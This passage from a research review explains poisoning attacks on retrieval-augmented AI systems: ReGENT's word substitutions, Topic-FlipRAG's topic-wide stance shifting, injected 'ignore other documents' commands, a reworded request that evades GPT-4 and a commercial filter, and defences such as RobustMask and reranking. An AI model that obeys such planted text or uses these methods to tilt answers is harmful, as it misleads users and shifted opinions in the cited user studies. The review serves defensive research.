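When the addresses were hidden, the models lost 22 to 27 more points with the edited and re-dated documents than with real misleading pages. Hu and colleagues always used the two kinds together, so the table can't show how much of the loss came from the edits alone.

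The models relied heavily on web addresses. When the researchers swapped the addresses of correct and misleading documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. A model that favors familiar addresses will be less influenced by an edited copy on an unknown website. But it would probably be misled if someone edited the page on the familiar site itself, for example by weakening a clause in the shop's own handbook.

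Accuracy rose when a reasoning model first removed documents that seemed irrelevant or unreliable and the documents' addresses were shown. GPT-5.4-mini went from 43% to 58% and Qwen3.8-27B from 43% to 59%. With addresses hidden, both reached only 43%. Reranking the documents by relevance and date, or listing the evidence from each before answering, made little difference or lowered accuracy in most of these tests.

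Hu and colleagues left larger models out of this experiment because of the cost, and newer models may resist altered passages better. But larger models also struggled with conflicting evidence that nobody had planted. With live web search, GPT-5.4 answered 70% of the same questions correctly. The researchers found that 89% of its errors involved failing to use evidence properly after retrieving it and 28% involved failing to find it, with some errors involving both.

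Health questions show how much the balance of evidence matters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) asked six models whether particular treatments work, using 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other health topics. Human assessors had already rated web documents on each question as helpful or harmful. The researchers added six kinds of machine-written misleading documents. One kind, fact inversion, edits a helpful document to reverse its claims. Another, Liar, is a new document written to support the wrong answer.

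The table shows the range of accuracy across the six models when each received a neutrally worded question and at most one document.

| Document supplied | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63–89% | 86–95% |
| Helpful | 93–99% | 91–95% |
| Fact inversion | 28–38% | 64–83% |
| Liar | 0–4% | 15–31% |

Reversing the claims in a sound document often misled the models, but writing a false document from scratch misled them far more. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the argument in a new document can be more fluent because it doesn't have to follow existing wording. They also suggest that safety training emphasized COVID-19 misinformation more, which would explain the gap between the two sets of questions. If so, a model's resistance on a well-known topic is weak evidence of how it would treat an obscure one.

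The study also varied the wording of the questions. One version presupposed the correct answer and another presupposed the wrong one, using phrases such as "My doctor told me that" or "I don't believe that". Without a document, GPT-4.1 answered 93% of general health questions correctly when the wording presupposed the correct answer and 67% when it presupposed the wrong one. With a fact-inverted document, its accuracy fell to 40% and 35% respectively, so the document affected this model much more than the wording did. Wording still made a large difference for a version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 58% and 29% with the same documents.

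Amirshahi and colleagues describe questions that lean towards the right answer as consistently the safest, but their tables contain exceptions. With fact-inverted documents on COVID-19, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 83% when the question leaned towards the wrong answer and 74% when it leaned towards the right one. The wordings also differ in more than stance, since one cites a doctor and the other expresses doubt.

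GPT-4.1 was the only model tested on mixtures of helpful and misleading documents. Given a Liar document and a truth-leaning question on general health, it answered correctly 2% of the time. Adding one helpful document raised this to 39% when it came first and 45% when it came second.

Accuracy was much higher when a clear majority of the passages were sound. When eight of ten passages were helpful and two came from fact-inverted documents, GPT-4.1 answered 96% of general health questions correctly, even when the wording leaned towards the wrong answer. When the proportions were reversed, it answered 26% correctly, even when the wording leaned towards the right answer. The larger group always came first, so these tests don't fully separate the effect of order from that of proportion, but order made only a modest difference in the tests with two documents.

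A retriever may not return that majority. When a reranker chose ten passages from the whole collection, more than nine on average came from the machine-written misleading documents, and GPT-4.1 answered only 13% of neutral general health questions correctly. This is partly because the collection held six such documents for every helpful one, so they would have filled over three quarters of the places even if the reranker had chosen at random.

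This suggests that the shop would benefit from stating the refund rule in several separately controlled places, because if someone altered only the handbook, the other copies would contradict it. This wouldn't help if the retriever found only the handbook, or if the shop generated the other copies from it automatically.

### Hedging and tone

Changing "usually" to "may" makes a passage sound less certain, but early research suggested that tone had little influence on models. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models real web pages with conflicting answers to contested questions. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question, while features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect.

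Later experiments found larger effects from certainty and authority. *One Shot Dominance* found that signs of authority made false documents much more persuasive. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), one model answered multiple-choice questions accompanied by a misleading note. Assertive wording raised the error rate by 16 points compared with hedged wording, and by 27 points when the note also gave a false reason. Attributing the note to the session's organiser or a named professor, instead of another participant, raised it by about 10 points, or about 25 with a false reason.

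A hedged note from a participant, placed after the answer options, raised the error rate from 0.9% to 6.6%. An assertive note from the organiser in the same place raised it to 49.9%. Adding a false reason to that note and moving it before the question raised the error rate to 90%. The experiment used one model and one language. In a repeat with different wording, only the effect of certainty was reliable. The size of the effect may also not carry over to handbook passages, since they differ from personal notes.

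The contradictions in RAGSTRESS don't follow the same pattern. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 59% with hedged contradictions, 50% with moderate ones and 59% with bold ones. Each article still contained the correct answer, so a bold contradiction may have made the conflict easier to notice. Yang, Ma and Du varied how authoritative the statement sounded along with how certain it was, so their effects can't be separated. Bolder wording therefore seems to persuade models only in some settings.

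A document's tone might also affect the tone of the answer. *TA-RAG* (2026) argues that the style of the retrieved documents, such as the formality of a clinical protocol, largely determines how a response sounds, so an instruction to use plain language or show empathy has to counteract the style of everything the model has just read. If that is right, someone could make an assistant sound colder or more official by rewriting its sources without changing any facts.

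Research on expressions of certainty has mostly tested whether models treat a claim as true. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies in which words expressing certainty or doubt affected models' judgements of accuracy and misinformation. With the refund edit, the question is whether the customer receives a weaker promise. Selvam and Ghosh's 15 negation and modality edits come closest to testing this, but they are too few to give a reliable rate and they mix qualifiers with reversals.

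### Separating an edit from ordinary variation

Two answers, one from before an edit and one from after it, may differ because of the edit or because of ordinary variation.

Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, describe a way to separate the two. They ask each question twice with each version of the documents and compare how often the answers agree. Write B₁ and B₂ for the answers before the change and A₁ and A₂ for those after it. The function k equals 1 if two answers have the same meaning and 0 if they don't:

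w = ½ [k(B₁, B₂) + k(A₁, A₂)]

c = ¼ [k(B₁, A₁) + k(B₁, A₂) + k(B₂, A₁) + k(B₂, A₂)]

excess change = w − c

Here w is the agreement between answers from the same version, and c is the agreement between answers from different versions. The overall result is the average of w − c over all questions.

For example, suppose both answers before the edit are "you will normally get a refund". If both answers after it are "you might get a refund", then w is 1, c is 0 and the excess change is 1. If one answer after it says "might" and the other still says "will normally", then w and c are both 0.5 and the excess change is 0. Someone who compared only one answer from before the edit with the "might" answer would have concluded that the edit caused the difference, although the four answers together give no clear evidence of an effect.

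Ning and Li applied this to a system whose document collection grew, with no attacker involved. For 400 questions, 21.1% of answer pairs from different versions of the collection disagreed in meaning, compared with 10.9% of pairs from the same version. The excess, about 10 percentage points, is roughly half of the apparent change. When they compared exact wording after minor clean-up, 81.2% of pairs from different versions disagreed, compared with 74.8% from the same version, so counting every change in wording would have greatly exaggerated the effect. On a separate set of 200 questions, the excess disagreement in meaning was only 2.1 points.

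Most of these changes didn't show up in accuracy, which fell by only 1.5 points on the 400 questions because some answers became correct while others became wrong. Many more changed from one answer to another without either matching the reference. On 40 questions, the two answers from the smaller collection agreed with each other, as did the two from the larger collection, but the pairs differed in meaning. Those questions are worth having a person review, although a change may be an improvement. In one case, the larger collection let the system name an actor when it had previously answered that it didn't know.

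Random variation can make an individual answer right or wrong, so over hundreds of questions much of its effect on accuracy cancels out. The drops of 25 to 71 points that Yang, Ma and Du found under factual corruption are far too large to be due to chance, but the differences of up to three points between subtle and obvious edits could be. Chance has a larger effect on scores from small test sets. GPT-4.1's score of 89% on general health questions without documents has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100% because it rests on only 27 questions.

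Random differences don't cancel out in a count of changed answers, because each one adds to the total. An operator who checks a knowledge base this way after each update therefore needs the repeated answers as a baseline. Ning and Li kept the retrieved documents fixed between repeats, so an operator whose system also varies in its search results would need to repeat the search as well. Each version needs at least two answers, and the shop would probably need more to measure the refund edit, because a weaker qualifier is likely to change only some answers.

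## Replacing a few words with near-synonyms

The shop's old memo on refusing opened goods already contains the advice an attacker wants, so the attacker only has to change enough words to raise its rank. In 2025, Song and colleagues presented ReGENT, a word-substitution method that automates this kind of edit.

The attacker in ReGENT can read the documents in the collection, ask the system questions and see which documents reached the top k, but not their order. The attacker can add documents but can't alter existing ones. ReGENT therefore adds an altered version of a document, so an edit history would show a new document but no changes to existing ones.

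The attacker's objective is to choose substitutions δ that

maximise the number of questions q for which G(q, R(q, D ∪ {d′})) = y*

subject to d′ = d ⊕ δ and sim(d, d′) ≥ τ

Here d is the original document, d′ is the version with the substitutions, and D is the collection. R returns the top-k documents for the question, G is the generator's answer, and y* is the answer the attacker wants. The second line requires the similarity between d and d′ to be at least a threshold τ, which Song and colleagues set at 97%. Without this constraint, the attacker could rewrite the document completely.

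### How ReGENT chooses the words

The attacker trains a surrogate retriever, a local model that imitates the real system's rankings, because testing every possible substitution on the real system would take too many queries. In the first training stage, the surrogate uses 6,837 search questions to learn to distinguish documents the real system returns from random ones. In the second, it learns to distinguish the real system's top three documents from near misses; 20 examples were enough.

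The second stage raised the share of the real top three that the surrogate also ranked in its top three from 27% to 59% on factual questions and from 48% to 88% on contested ones. Without it, the attack's overall success rate fell from 45% to 21% on factual questions and from 47% to 22% on contested ones. The attacker gets the training data by asking the assistant to list the documents it retrieved, so an operator could watch for large numbers of such requests.

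ReGENT then estimates how much each word matters by deleting it and measuring the change in the surrogate's relevance score:

importance of word j = |rel(q, d) − rel(q, d without word j)|

For example, if deleting "reimbursement" changed the memo's score from 0.70 to 0.73, the word's importance would be 0.03. The method also favours positions where earlier substitutions worked, and adds some randomness so that it keeps trying other positions.

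Replacement words come from the question and from a general vocabulary, with a preference for the question's own words. A small neural network picks one, and learns from a reward after each step t:

reward = λ · [rel(q, dₜ) − rel(q, dₜ₋₁)] + g − penalty

The first term is the gain in relevance, weighted by λ. The second, g, is a language model's score, from 0 to 1, for how much the answer draws on the document. The penalty is meant to keep the text natural and applies only if the altered document's similarity to the original falls below τ.

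The score g measures whether the answer uses the document, regardless of whether the answer agrees with it. Leaving g out lowered success from 45% to 40% on factual questions and from 47% to 44% on contested ones. With 100 questions of each kind, those are differences of five and three questions, so most of the effect probably came from the gain in relevance. Optimising the document for one question took one to 15 minutes.

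### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

Song and colleagues used 100 factual questions from MS MARCO, with a collection of 8.8 million passages. They also used 100 contested topics from ProCon, a section of Encyclopaedia Britannica that sets out arguments for and against, with a collection of about 2,000 documents. The retriever, Co-Condenser, passed the top three documents to one of three generators.

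| Questions | Generator | Share of words changed | Reached the top three | Changed the answer once retrieved | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 65% | 69.2% | 45% |
| Factual | Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.6% | 66% | 66.6% | 44% |
| Factual | GPT-4o | 4.5% | 64% | 62.5% | 40% |
| Contested | Llama-3-8B | 3.1% | 79% | 59.4% | 47% |
| Contested | Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.1% | 75% | 54.6% | 41% |
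| Contested | GPT-4o | 3.1% | 74% | 58.1% | 43% |

The documents averaged 110 to 120 words, so ReGENT typically changed four or five words in each. The measured similarity to the original was above 99% in every row.

The overall rate is the product of the other two. *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author, states this explicitly. With Llama-3-8B, 0.65 × 0.692 gives 0.45 on factual questions, and 0.79 × 0.594 gives 0.47 on contested ones.

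With 100 questions, each overall rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the table can't show which generator is most vulnerable. The researchers also didn't adjust the rates for ordinary variation between answers, although they ran the generators at a setting that makes answers nearly repeatable.

On contested questions, altered documents were easier to get into the top three but less likely to change the answer. Song and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of documents on each side, but their method of choosing documents probably contributed too. For contested topics, they took documents with the desired stance from the surrogate's top 20 and tried them in turn until one entered the top three. The 79% is therefore the chance that at least one of several documents could reach the top three. An attacker who has only the shop's one memo would probably succeed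 less often.

For factual questions, GPT-4o wrote a document supporting the wrong answer, and the researchers requested a new one if the document already ranked in the top three. These tests therefore combine new false information with an edit meant to raise the document's rank. For comparison, the researchers added one sentence stating the wrong answer, without substituting any words. That sentence reached the top three for 84% of questions and succeeded on 40% overall, only five points below ReGENT. The contested questions are a better test of word substitution because their documents already existed.

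### A prompt that warns the generator

As a defense, Song and colleagues also prompted the generator to give natural, credible answers and warned it to disregard documents meant to force a response. The table shows overall success with Llama-3-8B, with and without the warning.

| Attack | Factual | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution (ReGENT) | 45% → 42% | 47% → 38% |
| Injected command to give a certain answer | 33% → 31% | 61% → 32% |
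| Injected command that also says to ignore the other documents | 42% → 18% | 98% → 27% |

With the warning included, ReGENT went from the least successful of the three attacks on contested questions to the most successful. The warning describes commands, and a document with swapped words contains none. The warning still reduced ReGENT's success on those questions by nine points, so an operator loses little by including it.

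Training a model to reason also seems to protect it more against commands than against false evidence. *AdversarialCoT* compared Qwen2.5-7B with a similar model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The command to ignore other documents succeeded on 65% of questions with Qwen2.5-7B and 32% with the reasoning model, while PoisonedRAG's false documents succeeded on 58% and 51%, respectively.

The three human raters also favoured ReGENT. They rated its documents about as natural on factual questions (4.5 out of 5) as on contested ones, and again rated the injected commands below 2. They found the assistant's reasoning natural in 90% and 97% of ReGENT's cases, compared with 35% to 84% for the injections.

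These ratings cover only the 17 factual questions and 49 contested ones on which all three attacks succeeded. A document that is only a command is also easy to outscore on naturalness. Song and colleagues mixed unaltered documents into the set but report no average for them, so the ratings don't show how much less natural the substitutions made the text.

### How noticeable the changes are

ReGENT's published examples contain obvious errors, although Song and colleagues call the changes imperceptible. In a document about moving Halloween to a Saturday, ReGENT changed "43% more pedestrians dying" to "43% more Halloween dying". In one about digestion, "a critical organ" became "a that organ" and "dietary fats" became "dietary produces". The assistant repeated "dietary produces" in its answer, where a customer could see it. The answer named both the correct organ, the pancreas, and the liver,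 so the attack could count as successful even when the answer was partly right.

"Halloween" and "produces" both come from the question, and "Halloween" is not a synonym for "pedestrians". An editor could therefore look for passages that repeat words from a likely question where they make no sense.

The similarity score did not detect these errors. ReGENT calculates this score with the surrogate retriever, the model whose relevance scores it is trying to raise. Such a score can also stay high when the meaning changes, as happened in Frias's audit.

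People often notice such changes, even though they are described as "imperceptible". *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) surveyed 378 participants on more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by nine attacks. The participants identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered and picked out 52.4% of the changed words. The attacks targeted text classifiers, not retrievers, and a customer who isn't looking for alterations would probably notice fewer.

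An attacker could restrict the substitutions to true synonyms, but they would then raise a document's rank less. *MEMSAD* (2026), a study of poisoned memory in AI agents, gives a simple limit. If each synonym moves a document's embedding by at most ε, then after r substitutions

|rel(q, d′) − rel(q, d)| ≤ r · ε

where the question's embedding has length 1. For example, five substitutions that each move the embedding by at most 0.004 can raise the score by at most 0.02. This is enough to overtake a close rival but not to bring in a document that ranks far below.

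Experiments by a separate group fit this limit. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also targeted Co-Condenser and included a version of the attack that only substitutes synonyms. This version moved 47% of documents that started at ranks 101 to 200 into the top ten, 33% of those from ranks 201 to 1,000, and 16% of those from further down.

The full version of Wei and colleagues' attack also appends a related document to the target before substituting words. In a test on shorter passages, it brought 64.7% of them into the top 1,000 when each replacement needed a similarity of at least 0.80 to the original word. Raising this minimum to 0.90 cut the figure to 38.4%. They measured only rankings, not how often the answers changed.

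### Newer generators and rerankers

The three generators in the ReGENT tests date from 2024. Newer generators also follow poisoned documents, though the evidence comes from different attacks. *RefineRAG* starts with five machine-written false passages per question and swaps words to raise their ranking. It succeeded on 84% and 75% of questions from two datasets with DeepSeek-R1, and on 81% and 73% with Qwen3-Max. As in the PoisonedRAG tests, five poisoned passages competed for five retrieval places.

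*AdversarialCoT* adds only one document, which a language model rewrites for up to three rounds in response to the target system's answers and reasoning. It misled Qwen3 on 71% to 80% of questions, depending on the dataset. On questions from MS MARCO, the rewriting raised retrieval success from 76% to 91% and generation success from 53% to 78%. Neither study altered existing documents, so their results don't show how often ReGENT would succeed with newer generators.

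The main ReGENT tests also had no reranker. In a smaller, 50-question test, Song and colleagues used Co-Condenser to reorder keyword search results, and separately combined the two kinds of search. ReGENT succeeded more than 40% of the time in both cases. However, Co-Condenser embeds the question and the document separately, while many rerankers read them together, which takes longer but allows a closer comparison.

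Wei and colleagues passed their successfully promoted documents through a reranker of this second kind, which ordered lists of 100. Of the documents that had started at ranks 101 to 200, 13.5% finished in the top ten, compared with only 4.9% of those that had started beyond rank 1,000. A random order would have put 10% there, but Wei and colleagues conclude that the attack remains effective against the reranker.

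In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested rerankers against false passages. They trained each reranker on 1,000 ordinary questions, with no examples of attacks. They also added the user's question to every candidate passage before scoring, so that passages already containing it gained no advantage. With Llama-3-8B on one dataset, this cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 73% to 35% and of prompt injection from 67% to 2%.

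They then wrote more coherent false passages, which succeeded 63% of the time against the same reranker. Changing about five characters per passage raised this to 72%. The attacker needs the reranker's parameters to choose those characters. Changes chosen with one reranker gave almost no benefit against another. In four tests on two datasets, success was between 2.6 points lower and 0.2 points higher than with the unchanged passages. An operator who trains a reranker and keeps it private would therefore probably prevent the increase to 72%, but not the initial 63%.

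### Defences against swapped words

Some defences make the ranking depend less on any particular word. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* repeatedly replaces words in a document with random synonyms and averages the resulting scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *RobustMask* that the method's robustness guarantee requires the defender to know which synonyms the attacker can use.

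RobustMask hides random words instead. It makes many copies of a document, each with different words hidden, compares each copy with a competing document and takes a vote. If an attacker has changed four words and each copy hides half of the text, all four stay visible in only about 6% of copies. RobustMask cut the success of PRADA, an earlier word-substitution attack, from 57.4% to 16.7%, while ranking quality on ordinary searches fell by 1% to 2%. For more than 20% of candidates in the top ten, it also guaranteed that changing up to 30% of a document's words would not break the ranking. Liu and colleagues designed it for the reranking stage, so a system without a reranker would have to add one.

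Filters that look for suspicious embeddings perform worse, because replacing words with synonyms barely changes an embedding. The detector in *MEMSAD* caught none of the poisoned entries from one attack after synonyms replaced some of their words. Adding a check on character patterns raised the detection rate to 40%.

Another defence is to paraphrase every document before retrieval. According to *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), this can make some poisoned text ineffective, and it might replace the words an attacker chose. But Belem and colleagues found that models often change how certain a statement sounds when they paraphrase it, so this defence could itself change "may be granted" to "will be granted".

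Operators can also search for near-duplicates. If an attacker adds an altered copy and the original stays in the collection, a similarity score above 99% reveals the pair. The shop's editor could then compare the old and new memos word by word and see that "reimbursement" was changed to "money back". This would not have worked in ReGENT's factual tests, because the documents that GPT-4o wrote had no original in the collection.

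## Rewriting a document to tilt answers on a whole topic

ReGENT optimises each document for a single question, but people ask about the same issue in many ways. Someone who wants to turn the public against refund laws would have to anticipate "Should the law require shops to give refunds?", "Do refund rules hurt small shops?" and dozens more. Topic-FlipRAG (Gong and colleagues, 2025) alters a document so that it ranks well for a whole set of related questions, to push the answers to all of them towards one side.

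### One question at a time

*FlippedRAG*, an earlier attack that shares six authors with Topic-FlipRAG, handles one question at a time. The attacker picks a contested question and a side, finds documents that already take that side, and adds a short string to the start of each. Software chooses the string using a surrogate retriever, as in ReGENT. The documents' arguments don't change, so this is a ranking edit.

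The researchers tested the attack on 30 contested questions from ProCon, with three generators and four retrievers. They altered three to ten documents per question, and the generator received the top three passages. They counted an attack as a success if the answer moved at least one step towards the attacker's side, for example from opposed to neutral. This happened for 30% to 57% of questions, depending on the retriever, the generator and the side. When the researchers asked each question twice with unaltered documents, 7% to 10% of the answers moved that way by chance. In one example, the attack changed the system's answer on corporal punishment in schools from strongly opposed to supportive.

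Success rose more slowly after the attacker had altered three documents, because three were usually enough to fill every place among the retrieved documents. Enlarging the collection from 2,000 to 100,000 documents weakened the attack only a little.

The main drawback is that every question needs its own altered documents. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 documents per 100 questions for FlippedRAG and about 24 for Topic-FlipRAG, which works out to five documents for every 21 questions.

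### Adding the points a document lacks

Suppose a consumer advice site has an article that argues against compulsory refunds because they are expensive for small shops. The article ranks well for questions about small shops, but poorly for questions about prices, fraudulent returns or customers' rights.

In the first stage of Topic-FlipRAG, a language model identifies points that the questions share and checks which of them the document lacks. It then adds the missing points by substituting words, rewriting sentences and inserting short phrases. In the refund article, it might add a phrase about fraudulent returns and reword a sentence about costs to also mention prices. The article still argues against compulsory refunds but now covers more of what people ask.

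The problem that this stage tries to solve can be written as follows:

maximise (1/|Q|) · Σ rel(q, d′), summed over every question q in Q

subject to edit(d, d′) ≤ 0.2, sim(d, d′) ≥ 0.85 and stance(d′) = the attacker's side

Here Q is the set of questions, |Q| is the number of questions, d is the original document and d′ is the edited one. The first line is the edited document's average relevance across all the questions. The attacker would prefer to optimise the stance of the answers directly, but can't calculate how each change of wording would affect the generator. The attacker therefore optimises relevance instead, assuming that a one-sided document will shift the answer towards its side once the generator receives it. In Song and colleagues' tests on contested questions, that happened a little more than half the time.

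The first constraint limits edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, measured here as a share of the text's length. A limit of 0.2 would allow changes to roughly 30 words of a 150-word article, far more than the few that ReGENT swaps.

The second constraint is meant to keep the overall meaning close to the original, but Frias's audit suggests that a high similarity score probably doesn't guarantee that the stance is unchanged.

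The third constraint therefore checks the stance separately at each editing step. When Gong and colleagues removed this check, the documents drifted towards neutral. They attribute the drift to the language model's own leanings, which enter the text along with the points the model adds.

The editing runs for five rounds. If every candidate in a round breaks a limit, the model edits more cautiously in the next one. If a candidate passes but uses less than three quarters of the permitted edit distance, the model edits more boldly. At the end, the attacker keeps the passing candidate with the highest average relevance.

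### A short string for the retriever

In the second stage, software appends a string of about ten tokens (words or parts of words) to the edited document. It chooses the string to raise the document's average relevance across the whole set of questions, scoring the string and document together. The limits on edit distance and similarity apply to the first stage, so the string is an addition beyond the changes they allow.

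Topic-FlipRAG uses a publicly available ranking model as its surrogate. Unlike FlippedRAG and ReGENT, it doesn't need the target system to reveal retrieved passages, so an operator couldn't detect it by watching for requests for those passages.

Such monitoring is unreliable even against FlippedRAG. In *FlippedRAG*, GPT-4 detected the researchers' original request for the retrieved text 90% of the time, and a commercial filter detected it every time. After the request was reworded, GPT-4 detected it 10% of the time and the filter never detected it.

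### How far the answers moved

Gong and colleagues tested the attack on more than 80 ProCon topics in four domains: health and environment, government and politics, education, and society and culture. GPT-4o wrote 40 questions for each topic, and the researchers removed those that were too similar. For each side of each topic, they altered the five documents least relevant to the questions. One of three retrievers (Contriever, ANCE or DPR) then passed three passages to Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B.

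A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored each answer as 0 for opposing, 1 for neutral or 2 for supporting. According to Wu and Saxena, Gong and colleagues validated this kind of scoring against human judgements. From the scores they calculated the average stance variation (ASV):

ASV = (1/n) · Σ |score after − score before|, summed over n answers

For example, suppose four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 2 before the attack and 2, 1, 1 and 1 after it. The changes are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the ASV is 0.75. But if the attacker wanted more support, the last answer moved the wrong way, and counting its change as −1 gives an average of 0.25. FlippedRAG uses this signed version under the same name, average stance variation, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable.

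With Contriever, Topic-FlipRAG produced an ASV of 0.48 to 0.50, about half of which was ordinary variation. The table shows each attack's ASV after subtracting that variation.

| Attack | Qwen2.5, against / for | Llama-3.1, against / for |
|---|---|---|
| PAT | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.04 |
| Collision | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.06 / 0.06 |
| PoisonedRAG (adapted) | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.14 / 0.10 |
| Topic-FlipRAG | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.26 / 0.24 |

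A net change of 0.25 would result if one answer in four moved by one step, or if one in eight moved from one side to the other. With the other two retrievers, the net change was 0.18 to 0.23. The attack therefore tilted the answers on a topic without making all of them one-sided.

The ASV varied widely between subjects. With Contriever and Llama-3.1, attacks against a position had an ASV of 0.64 on society and culture but only 0.30 on education, where unaltered documents already gave 0.18.

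One topic was whether binge-watching is good for people. When asked whether it is addictive or relaxing, the unaltered system gave a balanced answer. After the attack, the answer emphasised relaxation when the attacker wanted it to support binge-watching and addiction when the attacker wanted it to oppose binge-watching. Both versions could draw on reasonable points, so a user who saw only one would have little reason to suspect a problem.

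The comparison with PoisonedRAG is less favourable to Topic-FlipRAG than it looks, because Gong and colleagues left out part of the original attack. To adapt PoisonedRAG to whole topics, they inserted one randomly chosen question at the start of each existing document, without the false account that accompanies each question in the original attack. *FlippedRAG* tested PoisonedRAG with the false account included and separate documents for each question. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 57% of questions when the goal was support and 67% when it was opposition, compared with 63% and 53% for FlippedRAG. Topic-FlipRAG's advantage is therefore in covering many questions with the same documents, and the table doesn't show that it would beat PoisonedRAG on a single question.

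Gong and colleagues also tested each stage separately. In this comparison, 43% of the top three passages were on the attacker's side before the attack.

| Version | Share of the top three after the attack | Net change, Llama-3.1 | Net change, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added points only | 51% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Added string only | 59% | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Both | 70% | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The string raised the ranking about twice as much as the added points did, but the two had similar effects on the answers. Gong and colleagues conclude that the added points also help steer the generator once it has the document. With Llama-3.1, the two stages together had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, while with Qwen2.5 the combined effect was about equal to the sum. Adjusting the boldness of the edits from round to round mattered less, since fixed settings still gave a net change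 of 0.29 to 0.32, compared with 0.37 for the full method.

A real attacker could start with more relevant documents. When the researchers altered the five most relevant documents instead of the five least relevant, their share of the top three rose to 79%, and the net change with Llama-3.1 rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

More varied questions are harder to cover with one altered passage. Gong and colleagues grouped MS MARCO search questions into 29 topics of about 22 questions each, chosen to vary more within a topic than the ProCon questions did. They altered one low-ranked passage per topic and had full access to the ranking model. The passages climbed 521 places on average, and 79% of the resulting rankings were in the top 500, but only 18% were in the top 50, so a generator that reads the top three passages would rarely have received an altered one.

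### What users believed afterwards

Gong and colleagues also ran an experiment with 54 college students, in two groups of 27. One group used a question-answering service with unaltered documents, and the other used the same service after the attack. The students didn't know the purpose of the study. Each student asked the service questions in three rounds on each of two topics, then rated their opinion on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to a range from 0 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly in favour).

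The attack promoted the view that people should become vegetarian, and the average opinion was 0.45 in the group with unaltered documents and 0.61 in the group with altered ones. The attack opposed the view that humans should colonise space, and the average was 0.76 with unaltered documents and 0.59 with altered ones. The differences are 16% and 17% of the scale, or about one point each on a seven-point scale.

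*FlippedRAG* describes a similar experiment on three topics, also with two groups of 27. Here the ratings stay on the original scale from 1 (opposed) to 7 (in favour).

| Topic | Attacker's side | Unaltered documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | For | 4.88 | 5.55 |
| Corporate income tax | Against | 3.59 | 2.70 |
| Medical aid in dying | Against | 4.70 | 2.66 |

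All three differences were statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise because the groups were small. The 95% confidence interval for the first difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 0.04 to 1.30 points. The result is much clearer for medical aid in dying, where the average fell by two points and crossed the midpoint of the scale.

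In both experiments, people who had just used the altered system gave different opinions from people who had used the unaltered one. The researchers compared two groups rather than comparing the same people before and after, so some of the difference could have existed from the start, especially with only 27 people in each group. Participants may also have repeated arguments they had just read without agreeing with them.

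The experiments can't show whether the opinions lasted. Participants gave their ratings straight after using the service, without time to consult other sources or talk to anyone. Researchers would have to ask the same people again weeks later. Participants in the FlippedRAG experiment learned about the attack as soon as they finished, as its ethics approval required, so a later survey would have measured the opinions of people who knew the answers had been manipulated.

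### Defences

Perplexity filtering rejects text with unusually high perplexity, on the theory that artificially chosen words make a passage less natural. Gong and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 and found that the scores of Topic-FlipRAG's documents largely overlapped with those of ordinary ones, so a cut-off strict enough to catch the attack would also reject many sound documents. Only Collision's documents stood out clearly. In the FlippedRAG tests, PoisonedRAG's machine-written documents had unusually low perplexity, so a filter that rejects only high values would miss them too.

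A check for keyword stuffing did better against crude attacks. At one setting in *FlippedRAG*, it flagged 98% of PoisonedRAG's documents but only 25% of FlippedRAG's, and it wrongly flagged 7% of unaltered ones.

Random masking, the idea behind RobustMask, hides different words in several copies of a document so that a few chosen words can't decide its ranking. When Gong and colleagues averaged the results for three copies with less than 30% of the tokens hidden, Topic-FlipRAG still raised the ranking in more than 55% of cases and increased the share of top-three results favoring the attacker's side by more than 20 percentage points. Hiding more tokens weakened the attack but also damaged ordinary retrieval. In the FlippedRAG tests, masking up to 30% slightly increased the attack's success, which fell markedly only above 50%.

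RobustMask, which uses many more copies, did much better against an earlier word-substitution attack. Masking may also work less well against Topic-FlipRAG because the attack spreads the relevant points over up to a fifth of the text, so most copies would keep many of them.

FlippedRAG describes paraphrasing a whole collection as impractical, so it tests a defence in which a language model rewords each question before the search. This should weaken the attack because the attacker tuned the documents to the question's original wording. The defence reduced the attack's success rate from 63% to 40% and its signed ASV from 0.70 to 0.43. The real reduction may be smaller, because another table in the paper gives a success rate of 53% for what appears to be the same attack without the defence.

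A document tuned to a set of questions depends less on any particular wording, so rewording would probably help less against Topic-FlipRAG. Wu and Saxena list paraphrasing among the defences it evades.

Reranking could help because the attacker tuned the document to one ranking model, and a different model may not respond to the same words. Gong and colleagues retrieved with Contriever and reranked with DPR, the retriever that had held up best against most attacks, and this slightly reduced the attack's effect on rankings. Like Co-Condenser, DPR doesn't read the question and the passage together, so the test doesn't show how well the attack would work against a reranker that does. Wu and Saxena describe reranking as the most promising of the existing defences in the Topic-FlipRAG tests, but still insufficient.

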